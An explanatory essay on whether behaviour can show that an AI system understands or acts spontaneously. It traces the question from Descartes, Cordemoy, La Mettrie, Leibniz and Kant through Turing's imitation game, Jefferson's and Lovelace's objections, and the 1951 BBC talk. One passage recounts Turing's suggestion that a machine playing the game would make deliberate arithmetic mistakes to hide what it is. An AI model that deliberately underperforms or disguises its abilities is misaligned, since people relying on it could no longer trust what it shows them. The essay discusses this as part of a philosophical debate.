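# Can behaviour alone show that an AI system has genuine spontaneity or understanding?

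## The question and its first answers, from Descartes to Kant

Whether outward behaviour can show that something has a mind is an old problem in the philosophy of mind. René Descartes raised it about machines in 1637, and Alan Turing returned to it in 1950 with the imitation game, a conversation test for computers. It became a practical problem when language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, could hold conversations that people take for human ones. The question about understanding is whether a system that talks as a person does grasps what it is saying. The question about spontaneity is whether its thoughts originate with it or are fixed by outside causes.

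The same reply can come from different sources. Suppose someone writes, "It has rained all week and I still haven't planted the beans," and receives the reply, "They'll rot if you put them in now. Wait for the soil to dry." A neighbour who gardens could type that. So could a program that only searches a stored list of replies, if someone had paired this reply with this remark. A language model could also produce it word for word. If the neighbour understands the reply and the list-searching program does not, the difference must lie outside the reply, in what each would say next, in what happens inside each while it answers, or in how each came to use the words "beans" and "rot".

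### Indistinguishable to whom?

A system is behaviourally indistinguishable from a human when a given kind of judge, in a given test and a given time, cannot tell the two apart by what they do. In the Turing test, the best-known version, a judge converses by text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and must say which is the machine. According to *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably distinguish them. A judge who guesses blindly is right half the time, so "reliably" has to mean clearly more often than that.

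The definition doesn't specify the judge, the test or the length of time, and changing any of them can change the verdict. After one exchange about beans, the stored list does as well as the neighbour. If the judge then asks about starting the beans indoors, about peas, and about what the neighbour did last year, the list needs an entry for every turn the conversation might take. A judge who has never gardened may accept a bad answer that a grower would catch. If the test is conducted in text, the judge can't see hands or hear a voice.

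Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's own experiment illustrates this well, though they designed it for another purpose. They took a survey in which more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science had rated 30 statements about whether science describes reality, and had a language model impersonate each respondent. On average, the machine population's views came within a few percent of the human ones, but its answers were significantly more coherent. Checking for consistency would therefore help someone tell the two groups apart, while comparing averages would reveal little.

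### Two claims about behaviour

People who say that behaviour shows understanding or spontaneity may be making either of two claims. The constitutive claim is that behaving in the right way is all there is to understanding or spontaneity. The evidential claim is that the right behaviour is evidence of understanding or spontaneity, but that a system could behave that way and still lack them.

The two claims stand or fall in different ways. A single possible case of the right behaviour with no understanding behind it would refute the constitutive claim. It would not refute the evidential claim, just as smoke remains evidence of fire although theatres own smoke machines. What matters for the evidential claim is how often the behaviour turns up without the mind. Write B for the behaviour and U for understanding. Then, by Bayes' rule,

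odds of U after seeing B = odds of U before × P(B given U) / P(B given no U).

If a stored list is as likely as a gardener to give the bean reply, the fraction is 1 and the judge cannot use the reply to work out which of the two is on the line. The same words are good evidence when they come from the neighbour across the fence, because nobody knows of people who talk from stored lists. The strength of behaviour as evidence therefore depends on what else could have produced it, and that can change when engineers build something new.

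Even a defender of the constitutive claim, that understanding consists in behaviour, needs evidence in practice, because the relevant behaviour is very wide-ranging, much of it is only potential, and a five-minute conversation is only a sample of it.

### Understanding, aboutness and two theories of mind

Understanding is grasping what words or situations mean, as opposed to merely producing suitable responses. The parties dispute what this grasp consists in, so the definition does not settle the question by itself. On most accounts, understanding includes intentionality, the property of being about something, which has no special connection with intending. The neighbour's belief that the beans will rot is about the beans, and it would still be about them if mice had eaten them without her knowing.

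Behaviourism refers to two doctrines. In psychology, it is the programme, associated with B. F. Skinner, of explaining what organisms do by observable stimuli and responses. In philosophy, it is the stronger view that having a mental state is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways, which entails the constitutive claim.

Functionalism sounds similar, but the decisive difference is that it takes a system's internal states into account. Tobias Schlicht, in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes it as the usual philosophical backing for artificial intelligence. He explains that it identifies a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and the system's other states, whatever the system is made of. The relations to other states distinguish the gardener from the list, because her reply comes from a belief about wet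 soil that also makes her leave the spade in the shed and check the forecast, while the list's reply comes from a match between two strings. A functionalist can therefore say that the two differ mentally even though their outputs agree, without appealing to what either is made of.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It passes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. The software picks one token in accordance with those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. For a reply of n tokens to a prompt c, the probability of the whole is

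P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The probabilities come from training. Developers have the network guess the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the tokens that really came next a little more probable. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions. The model can compute the bean reply from numbers that carry the effects of many sentences about beans, rain and rot, so nobody needs to have stored the reply anywhere. This description leaves open whether anything in the process counts as understanding, much as a description of nerve cells firing would leave open whether the neighbour understands.

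### Three things that "spontaneous" can mean

In everyday speech, people often call an act spontaneous just because nobody predicted it. But even a die is unpredictable, and so is a language model whose software picks the next token partly by chance. Unpredictability also depends on what the observer knows. If the random numbers were recorded, anyone with the model and an exactly reproducible setup can replay the answer that seemed surprising.

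A more demanding sense of spontaneity is acting without an identifiable trigger. Suppose the neighbour, in the middle of the talk about beans, writes that her grandmother planted by the moon. Nothing in the previous message called for this remark, yet it fits. Such behaviour is stimulus-free, meaning it is not tied to any identifiable trigger in the speaker's surroundings, though it is still appropriate to them. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who revived Descartes' language test in the twentieth century, made this combination of stimulus-freedom and appropriateness central to it.

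In the most demanding sense, to be spontaneous is to determine oneself by reasons. The neighbour advises waiting because she judges the soil too wet, and she would take the advice back if somebody showed her that the bed drains well. Her advice is spontaneous in this sense because the judgement is hers and depends on her reasons for it, even if a remark prompted her or her friends could have predicted every word. Spontaneity, in the sense at issue with minds and machines, is thought or action that originates in the agent instead of being fixed by outside causes, and that is neither random nor merely unpredictable. Self-determination by reasons is an account of what this spontaneity is, whereas stimulus-free speech is one possible sign of it.

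### Descartes' two tests

Descartes came to the question from physiology. In Part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he described the heart, nerves and muscles as the workings of a machine, and then asked how one could tell a machine from the creature it copied. He thought this was impossible for animals, since nothing would distinguish a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey. But he gave two ways to detect a machine in human shape, and called both very certain.

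Descartes's first test is of language. He granted that a machine might utter words, even words that suit what happens to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place or crying that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged its words "so diversely", in the translation Massey gives in *Descartes's two tests for mind*, that it had a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people do. The second test is of action. A machine might do several things better than any human but would still fail at others, which would show that it acts from the arrangement of its organs and not from understanding.

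Both tests rest on the premise that reason is "a universal instrument", useful in every situation, whereas an organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. Descartes thought life presents too many situations for any machine to have an arrangement for each. He called such a machine "morally" impossible, which in his time meant impossible for all practical purposes, but he did not claim that the idea was contradictory. He also recognised that some animals and devices outdo people at particular tasks, as a clock does at measuring time. He replied that if excellence at one task proved a mind, the excellent animal would have more mind than any of us and would do better at everything.

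Descartes explained what counts as speech more exactly in a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, reproduced on the page *Descartes on the significance of language*, than in the *Discourse*. He wrote that none of our outward actions shows that the body contains a thinking soul, except words or other signs that are relevant to a topic and express no passion. "Other signs" covers the signing of deaf people. The relevance condition excludes parrots but not the mad, whose talk has a topic even when it does not follow reason. The condition about passion excludes the magpie that says good-day to its mistress because it has always had a titbit for saying so. The test is therefore less demanding than it looks, since what is said need not be wise or true.

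The same letter also shows that Descartes was more confident that speech proves thought than that a lack of speech disproves it. In the *Discourse* he concluded from animals' lack of speech that they have no reason at all. To Newcastle he conceded that one might conjecture some less perfect kind of thought in animals, since their organs are so like ours. His only objection was that they would then need immortal souls, which is hard to believe of oysters and sponges. That objection is theological, and it leaves passing the test as much stronger evidence for thought than failing it is against thought.

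Descartes's premise is less plausible now. The machines he knew had a separate mechanism for each performance. Turing showed in 1937 that a single machine can compute any computable sequence, so varied behaviour no longer requires a matching variety of parts. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark that large language models appear to do what Descartes declared inconceivable. If they are right, we can no longer infer from flexible conversation that something beyond mechanism is involved, though it does not follow that the mechanism understands nothing.

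### Cordemoy's doubt about other people

Descartes had asked how to recognise a machine that resembles a human. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy, a Parisian lawyer, asked in *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech* (1668) how he could know that the bodies around him, so like his own, were not machines. He resolved not to credit a body with a soul as long as the arrangement of its organs could explain what it did.

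Most of what people do does not meet the rule, because their organs alone might explain why they eat, sleep, seek shade and run from danger. Cordemoy was more impressed by bodies that left food and shelter and went resolutely towards their own destruction, because a mechanism fitted for self-preservation should not do so. Speech impressed him most. He held that to speak is to utter words that are relevant and differ from the ones heard. An engine could pronounce words, but only those its maker designed it to pronounce, and always in the same order. An echo returns what it receives, and a parrot repeats what people have drilled into it.

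Cordemoy added a check that Descartes did not have. He could agree with another person to change a word's meaning, and afterwards only those who knew of the agreement understood the word. Because the two had just made up the convention, it could not already have been present in the other person's organs.

In his final list, Cordemoy requires that the other body's signs have no regard to its present state or its "conservation" (self-preservation), agree with the signs he uses for his thoughts, give him new ideas that bear on what he had in mind, and connect at length with his own. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* (2026), a manuscript under peer review that revives the Cartesian test for language models, misprints "conservation" as "conversation", which loses the link with Cordemoy's remarks on food and danger. Cordemoy reported thousands of such trials. He also noticed that people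 sometimes tried to deceive him, but he still believed that they had thoughts, because they could not hide thoughts without having them.

Descartes and Cordemoy treated speech as evidence of a mind, not as the mind itself, because they thought the mind was a distinct substance that nobody can see from outside. Chomsky, whom the 2026 manuscript quotes, compares the Cartesian tests to a litmus test for acidity, in which red paper indicates a property that the liquid has whether or not anyone tests it. This is a very confident form of the evidential claim (Cordemoy called his reason "infallible"), and the confidence rested entirely on the belief that no mechanism could pass the tests.

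### La Mettrie's reply

The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie attacked that belief in *Man a Machine* (1748). He praised Descartes for having proved that animals are machines and extended the proof to people. Gunderson (1964), in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, and Machines*, identifies the two passages in which La Mettrie discussed speech.

La Mettrie proposed sending an ape, neither too young nor too old and with an intelligent face, to school with Johann Conrad Amman, a physician who had taught deaf pupils to speak, read and write. He reasoned that an ape sees and hears, imitates well and has organs much like ours, so with proper training it might learn to pronounce a language "and consequently to know" it, and would then be "a little gentleman". His book treated an ape as a machine, so he was proposing to teach a machine to talk.

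In the other passage, La Mettrie considers whether an engineer could build a talking man. Jacques de Vaucanson had made a mechanical duck and a mechanical flute player, and the flute player had taken more skill. La Mettrie thought a talking man would take even more, but that nobody should still consider it impossible, "especially in the hands of another Prometheus".

La Mettrie's evidence was thin. He had no talking ape and relied on a traveller's tale about a parrot that conversed rationally. He also challenged his opponents to name an experiment that proved him wrong, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. His argument is better than his evidence because it separates two inferences that Descartes had combined. Descartes inferred thought from speech, and something immaterial from thought. La Mettrie kept the inference from behaviour to intelligence, and asked why we should deny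 intelligence to apes and beavers if they do things that require it. But he rejected the inference to something immaterial, and took thought to be a property of organised matter, like electricity or motion. He did not know how matter comes to think, and said he was content not to know.

### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had made that gap in La Mettrie's account his whole argument a generation earlier. In *Monadology*, which he began writing in 1714, he asks the reader to imagine a machine built to think, feel and perceive. If it were enlarged, keeping its proportions, until one could walk into it as into a mill, one would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing that would explain a perception. He concluded that perception belongs to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

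The argument infers what a machine is from what a visitor sees inside it, but a visitor can miss what is there. Someone who inspects the cogwheels of a real mill one by one will not see flour-making in any of them either. To see it, they have to follow how the wheels, the stones and the grain work together. A functionalist would say that thinking also lies in the causal organisation, so inspecting the parts one by one is the wrong way to look for it.

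Leibniz's argument also relies on his definition of perception, given a few paragraphs before the tour of the mill, as a state that represents many things in one unified thing. A machine is a collection of parts, so on his view it lacks the needed unity however cleverly the parts interact. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from a premise about unity that a materialist need not accept. The mill still raises a problem for judging minds by behaviour, because Leibniz claims that however well the machine behaves, an investigator who went inside would find nothing that explains a perception.

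### Kant on receptivity and the turnspit

Immanuel Kant made spontaneity part of his account of understanding. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he distinguished two sources of knowledge. Receptivity, which belongs to the senses, is the capacity to take in impressions when objects affect us. Spontaneity, which belongs to the understanding, is the capacity to produce representations oneself. The understanding forms concepts and uses them to judge. The neighbour's senses give her impressions of something dark, cold and damp. To judge that the soil is too wet for beans, she has to bring those impressions under concepts, combine them and take one thing as a reason for another. On this view, understanding is something a thinker does, and nothing that merely receives and passes on inputs has it.

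Schlicht reports a long disagreement over whether a machine could do what Kant thought the understanding does. Andrew Brook reads Kant as an early functionalist because Kant stayed neutral about what the mind is made of. Henry Allison objects that cognition, for Kant, is more than elaborate information processing, since the thinker must be aware of the judging as her own. Scholars also dispute whether the understanding's spontaneity is relative or absolute. Relative spontaneity means that the mind contributes something of its own, though earlier events may cause it to do so, and a machine might qualify. Absolute spontaneity means that no earlier event causes the act. Schlicht thinks that spontaneity, properly understood, seems incompatible with materialism.

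In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant rejected the view that an act is free if its cause lies inside the agent, calling it a "wretched subterfuge". By that standard, a projectile is free in mid-flight and a clock is free when it moves its own hands. Kant argued that every event in time follows from earlier events and that the past is no longer in anyone's power, so an agent whose causes all lie in time is never free at the moment of acting. This holds whether matter or ideas cause the act. Leibniz had called simple substances "incorporeal automata". In his account, nothing enters them from outside, and each state grows out of the one before. Kant replied that a will of that kind would have the freedom of a turnspit, a device for rotating roasting meat that moves by itself once someone has wound it up.

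Kant also denied that freedom is the absence of causes, since that would leave the agent to "blind chance". If we knew all of a person's motives and circumstances, he wrote, we could calculate her conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that she is free. On this view, unpredictability is not a mark of spontaneity. His solution was that the person as she appears in time is fully determined, while the same person as she is in herself determines her will by laws that she gives herself through reason.

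Many later philosophers have thought that Kant's solution assumes too much and that his comparison with a turnspit is unfair. A turnspit keeps turning after the meat is gone, whereas the neighbour changes her advice when she learns that the bed drains well. Perhaps such responsiveness to reasons is all the freedom worth having, even if causes stretching back before her birth produced it. Kant would answer that the past still settles how she responds. An observer can test whether someone's conduct follows the reasons on offer, but not whether it is independent of the whole of the past. Kant accepted this limit and held that our awareness of the moral law assures us of that freedom.

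### What they would make of a perfect imitation

None of the five held the constitutive claim. Suppose someone showed them a machine that talked and acted exactly like a person for as long as they cared to test it.

If a machine passed his tests, Descartes would have to conclude either that it has a rational soul, which on his theory only God could have put there, or that its organs alone can produce the behaviour, in which case the tests no longer detect a soul. He did not indicate which he would choose, because he did not expect the case to arise.

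Cordemoy faces a more uncomfortable choice. He would have to accept the machine as a fellow thinker under his list of signs, but his opening rule would rule this out once the builder explained how the machine worked. If he applied the rule, he would also lose his grounds for believing that other people think, because the same signs are his only evidence for that.

La Mettrie would say that it thinks, and that he had said so.

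A machine's fluent speech would not convince Leibniz that it understands. He held that body and soul run in step without acting on each other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains his view, my foot moves when I decide to move it because that motion was in its programme from the beginning. The same would be true of the tongue, so even a human body produces fluent speech mechanically. Leibniz also believed that everything has a mind or something like one, so he would attribute perceptions to the simple substances that make up the machine, but not to the machine as an assembly of parts.

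Kant could grant that a machine resembles a person in every observed respect and still ask whether it judges or merely runs. He considered the reverse case, in which a human being is an automaton like one of Vaucanson's, wound up by a supreme craftsman. Self-consciousness would make it a thinking automaton, he wrote, but its awareness of its own spontaneity would be a delusion. For Kant, therefore, neither a machine nor a person could settle the question by sincerely reporting that its thoughts are its own.

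## Turing's case for judging by behaviour, 1949–1952

In the late 1940s, engineers in Manchester and elsewhere built the first electronic computers that stored their own programs, and newspapers called them electronic brains. Geoffrey Jefferson, the professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, thought the name premature and said so in a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. In *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, Jefferson (1949) would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by "the chance fall of symbols". The machine also had to know that it had written the work.

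Nobody could check these conditions by reading the sonnet, because two poems could be identical even if one poet had felt grief and the other had shuffled words until they scanned. Jefferson therefore rejected the constitutive claim, and his view gave little support to the evidential claim, since he thought it easy to build a machine that signals pleasure or grief without feeling either. He also argued that a machine lacks spontaneity because it answers only the problems given to it, by a method "prearranged by its operator", whereas the human nervous system leaves a fringe in which free will may act.

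Turing, then working on the Manchester computer, replied in *The Times* two days later. He saw no reason why a computer should not enter any field that the human intellect covers and eventually compete on equal terms (Proudfoot, 2020, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*). He did not want to exclude sonnets either, though he granted that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would be the better judge of a machine's sonnet. He gave his serious reply the following year.

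### The imitation game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a guessing game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help him. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper a man plays against the machine, and most versions since have had one human and one machine.

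The interrogator may ask about almost anything, but only digital computers may take the machine's part. Turing noted that without this restriction, engineers might grow a whole person from a single skin cell, which would be impressive biology but not what people mean by constructing a thinking machine.

Turing's sample answers show what he expected of a good player. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since speed and accuracy would give it away. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, concludes that the test targets average rather than exceptional human intelligence, errors included.

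Turing admitted that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, because a machine could think in a way quite unlike ours and lose. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble us if a machine plays well anyway. He meant success to count in a machine's favour, without treating failure as proof that it cannot think.

He also made a forecast. In about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Schaffer, in *OK Computer*, puts it the other way round: the machine would get through about three times in ten. People often treat that 30 per cent as the pass mark, which Turing never did. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time still does clearly better than one who tosses a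 coin, so a machine that only just fulfilled the forecast would not be indistinguishable from a human even in a five-minute test. (Language models did considerably better than that in a study first reported in 2025.)

The time limit matters as much as the percentage. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC discussion with Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman, Turing described a version of the test judged by a jury of people who are not experts on machines. Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, and Turing guessed at least a hundred years.

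### Solipsism and Mr Pickwick

In the 1950 paper, Turing quoted Jefferson's demand for a sonnet and called it the argument from consciousness. He replied that, if we take the argument strictly, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own. Turing allowed that solipsism might be the most logical view to hold, but said that it makes exchanging ideas difficult. A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the opposite. Instead of arguing the point endlessly, he wrote, people usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

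A convention is weaker than evidence. Cordemoy, who had the same doubt about the bodies around him, said he had tested them thousands of times and believed he had learnt something from the tests. People who merely follow a convention may do so because it makes life easier, and they could refuse to extend it to machines without contradicting themselves. Turing needed a reason to extend it, and he looked for one in the oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

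Suppose a machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. He then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner says that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial old gentleman, reminds one of Christmas, which is a winter's day, and would hardly mind the comparison. The machine says it doubts he is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

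The exchange is a better test than the sonnet because somebody could have copied the poem, while each answer has to meet an objection that the examiner has only just thought of. The answers draw in turn on metre, on what flatters people and on what counts as typical. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance if the machine could keep them up. They partly meet Jefferson's condition that the machine should know what it has written, at least if knowing this means being able to explain and defend it. They are not evidence that the machine felt anything, which Jefferson also required. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he said that nobody has to solve the mystery before judging how well a machine can play the imitation game.

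Few people examine a machine in this way. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person takes the answers as they come, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for where they fail. Rapaport concludes that there is no single Turing test, only various tests of that general kind, and that a better question is whether a system passes many of them with many judges.

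### Three arguments from the game to thinking

Turing did not set out his reasoning in premises. Readers have found at least three arguments in it, which support different conclusions and fail in different places. The replacement argument comes from his remark that "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion":

1. "Can machines think?" has no meaning definite enough to answer. Ordinary usage does not supply one, and nobody should settle the matter by an opinion poll.
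2. When a question is too indefinite to answer, we should replace it with a definite one that is closely related to it.
3. "Can a digital computer do well in the imitation game?" is definite and closely related to it.
4. So we should ask about the imitation game instead.

This argument does not show that a successful machine thinks. Rapaport reads Turing as holding only that the machine would have passed. The argument supports the constitutive claim only if the new question is read as a definition of the old one. Andrew Hodges reads it this way in his biography of Turing, where he calls the test an operational definition of thinking. Premise 1 is open to doubt because a vague question can still be meaningful. "Is he bald?" is vague but usually has an answer. Premise 3 is even weaker, because the two questions are closely related only if doing well in the game amounts to thinking or is a sign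 of it, which is the point in dispute. Turing also forecast that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted, but a change in how people talk would not make what they say true.

The parity argument comes from the reply about solipsism:

1. I have good reason to believe that other people think, and my reason is what they say and do.
2. If behaviour gives me good reason in the case of people, the same behaviour gives me equally good reason in the case of a machine.
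3. A machine that does well under sustained questioning behaves in the same way in the relevant respects.
4. So I have as good reason to believe that the machine thinks as that other people do.

This supports the evidential claim, because it concerns what I have reason to believe and would hold even if thinking were quite distinct from behaviour. In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), Wolfe Mays, a colleague of Turing's at Manchester, resisted premise 1. He held that human thinking is mixed with sensing, feeling and willing, and that we would hesitate to credit experiences to a device that showed every sign of intelligence but looked very unlike a man. I believe that the neighbour thinks partly because she talks sensibly about beans, but also because she has a brain and a childhood, as I do, and I know from my own case that one such creature thinks. These further reasons don't apply to a computer,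 so someone can reject the parity argument without becoming a solipsist.

Another objection to premise 2 concerns what the machine was built to do, not anyone's appearance. If engineers built it to make judges take it for a person, that design is a possible explanation of its success, besides thinking. The same words may then be weaker evidence of thinking from the machine than from the neighbour, who wasn't built for that purpose. How much weaker depends on whether anything could succeed in that way for long without thinking.

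James Moor's *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976) takes up that question directly. Moor held that he believes other people think because their thinking is part of a theory that explains what they do, and that the theory postulates inner processes that handle information. He saw no reason why he could not come to know about a computer's thinking in the same way. His inductive argument runs roughly like this:

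1. The best explanation of why people can converse sensibly on any subject is that they have the inner processes we call thinking.
2. A machine that passes a rigorous test converses in the same way.
3. No rival explanation of the machine's success is as good.
4. So the machine probably thinks.

The conclusion is again the evidential claim, now stated as probable, and later findings can raise or lower that probability. This argument is better than the parity argument because it states what the inference depends on. Critics can challenge premise 2 by objecting that the test was too short or the judge too lenient, and premise 3 by examining the machine for a simpler explanation of its behaviour. If someone found a file of prepared answers to exactly the questions the judge had asked, Moor's own account would require him to withdraw the conclusion.

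This reading of Turing is doubtful. Newman said in the 1952 discussion that, as he understood the test, one was not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Proudfoot notes that Turing agreed. She also rejects the behaviourist reading, because a behaviourist would set the machine some tasks and have no use for deception or a human rival. The game measures how the interrogator responds, and an interrogator can be gullible.

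Proudfoot's own reading starts from Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, in which he called intelligence an "emotional" concept. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot compares this with a theory of colour on which an object is red if it looks red to normal viewers in normal conditions. Similarly, she suggests, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the actual world, in a game with no restrictions on subject. This comes close to the constitutive claim, but it makes the judge's response part of what thinking is, so behaviour alone would not suffice.

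The comparison with colour fails because knowing how a machine works can change whether it seems intelligent, whereas a tomato still looks red to someone who has studied optics. Turing remarked in the same report that one man may find a machine intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not. On Proudfoot's account, the first man's judgement is the one that counts, since average interrogators are not experts on machines. But it is unclear why the person who knows less about a machine should be the authority on whether it thinks.

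### Rules of conduct and Lady Lovelace's objection

Jefferson's other complaint, that somebody has arranged a machine's method in advance, corresponds to two objections in the 1950 paper. Turing called one the argument from informality of behaviour. It starts from the claim that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every circumstance. Drivers may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, for example, but a fault may show both lights at once. The objector reasons that people would be no better than machines if they lived by a complete set of rules, but no such set exists, so people are not machines.

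Turing first pointed out that this is a fallacy, because even if everything that lives by complete rules is a machine, something that doesn't live by them might still be one. He then distinguished two meanings of "rules". Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can know and follow, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". It is believable that no complete set of precepts exists. But we could never establish that there are no complete laws of behaviour, because we could only look for them by scientific observation and could never say that we had looked long enough.

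To show how hard it can be to discover a law from the behaviour it governs, Turing described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict its reply to an untried number.

This weakens the idea that stimulus-free speech is a sign of spontaneity. If an observer can find no trigger for the neighbour's remark about her grandmother and the moon, there may be no trigger, or there may be one the observer can't detect, like the rule behind Turing's sixteen-figure numbers. The manuscript *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* objects that in this sort of reply the mechanist assumes what he has to prove, that human speech has hidden causes of this kind. The objection is fair up to a point. Turing's program shows that behaviour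 without visible rules can have a rule behind it, but it gives no positive reason to think that human conversation does.

The other objection came from Ada Lovelace, who published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing considered a variant, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him very often. He said this was because he calculated what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way. That weakens his reply, since such surprises reflect his own careless calculations rather than any originality in the machine. He had a better argument against the variant's assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer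 can know every instruction and still have to run the program to find out what it does.

Turing expected critics to say that his surprise at a machine's output came from a creative act of his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit for it. He answered that this leads back to the argument from consciousness, which he regarded as closed. But the critic doesn't need to mention consciousness. Lovelace's objection is about where an idea came from, and surprise doesn't show that, because an unprepared observer can be surprised by an idea from any source.

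Turing's more serious answer was the learning machine. He proposed building something like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult one. Proudfoot, in a separate chapter on Turing and free will, collects his remarks on this from 1947 onwards. After some time the machine's instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", and it would then be like a pupil who had learnt much from his master but added much more by his own work. A teacher does not claim a pupil's discoveries unless he told the pupil about them. This answer does address the source of the idea, because nobody put into the machine what it now contributes. Kant would point out that the machine's education still came from outside. But so did the pupil's, so anyone who denies on that ground that the machine originates anything must say the same of the pupil.

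### The 1951 talk

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in which he explicitly discussed free will. He began with the universality of digital computers, meaning that one can replace any rival calculating machine because a programmer can have it work out what the other machine would print and then print the same. If some machine deserves to be called a brain, Turing argued, we need only program a digital computer to imitate it, "and it will also be a brain".

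Turing listed assumptions that one could reasonably challenge. The computer would need enough speed and a store at least a hundred times larger than that of the Manchester computer. The brain's behaviour would have to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied on the basis of quantum mechanics. And the machine to be imitated had to be "more like a calculator than a bulldozer". This last condition matters most for the constitutive claim. A computer that imitates a calculator does calculate, because a calculator only has to print the right answers, but a computer that imitates a bulldozer moves no earth. The step from imitating a brain to being one is therefore safe only if what matters about a brain is its output. Turing defended the comparison only by saying that he was speaking of mechanical analogues of brains, not of feet or jaws.

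Turing then raised the difficulty that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He saw two possible answers. The feeling of free will that we all have may be an illusion. Or we may really have free will although "there is no way of telling from our behaviour that this is so", in which case we must regard a machine as "a mere sham" however well it imitates a man. Turing said he did not know how we could ever decide between them.

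This is a large concession for Turing, who proposed judging by behaviour. If nothing in our behaviour reveals free will, the behaviour is equally likely with or without it, so no amount of talk is evidence either way. The constitutive claim then fails too, because two beings could behave alike when only one of them had free will.

Turing left out the possibility that something determined can also be free. If nothing determined is free, and a determined machine can behave just as a person does, then free and unfree behaviour can look the same, so either nobody is free or freedom doesn't show in behaviour. But many philosophers, known as compatibilists, accept the possibility Turing left out. If they are right, the machine's determined behaviour might be free in the same way as ours, and it would be wrong to call it a "sham".

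Later in the same talk, Turing sounded like a compatibilist. He granted that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but said we need not know what our orders will lead to, any more than we need to understand germination when we plant a seed. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something", and would not give all the credit to the programmer.

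Commentators disagree about how the two passages fit together. Jack Copeland, as Proudfoot quotes him, takes Turing to mean that a deterministic machine's appearance of free will is a sham, though we may still reasonably call the machine a brain. Proudfoot thinks Turing treated free will as he treated intelligence, so that an agent is free if it appears so to suitable observers in suitable conditions. For a machine, the observer would be a teacher who doesn't know its inner workings, and the conditions would be a long course of education. Neither reading fits the whole talk. Turing called the imitation a sham only on the supposition that human free will is real and undetectable, and Copeland leaves out that condition. Proudfoot's reading makes the supposition impossible, since free will would consist partly in how it appears, but Turing treated it as a possibility he could not exclude. The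 talk makes more sense if Turing had not settled the question, as he said himself.

### A roulette wheel in the machine

Turing said that, whichever alternative is right, a machine that is to imitate a brain must appear to have free will. He suggested that one way to do this would be to leave some of its choices to a chance device, such as a roulette wheel or a piece of radium. He added that this was not necessary, because it is easy to design machines whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how they work. In 1948 he had suggested using the digits of π for this purpose.

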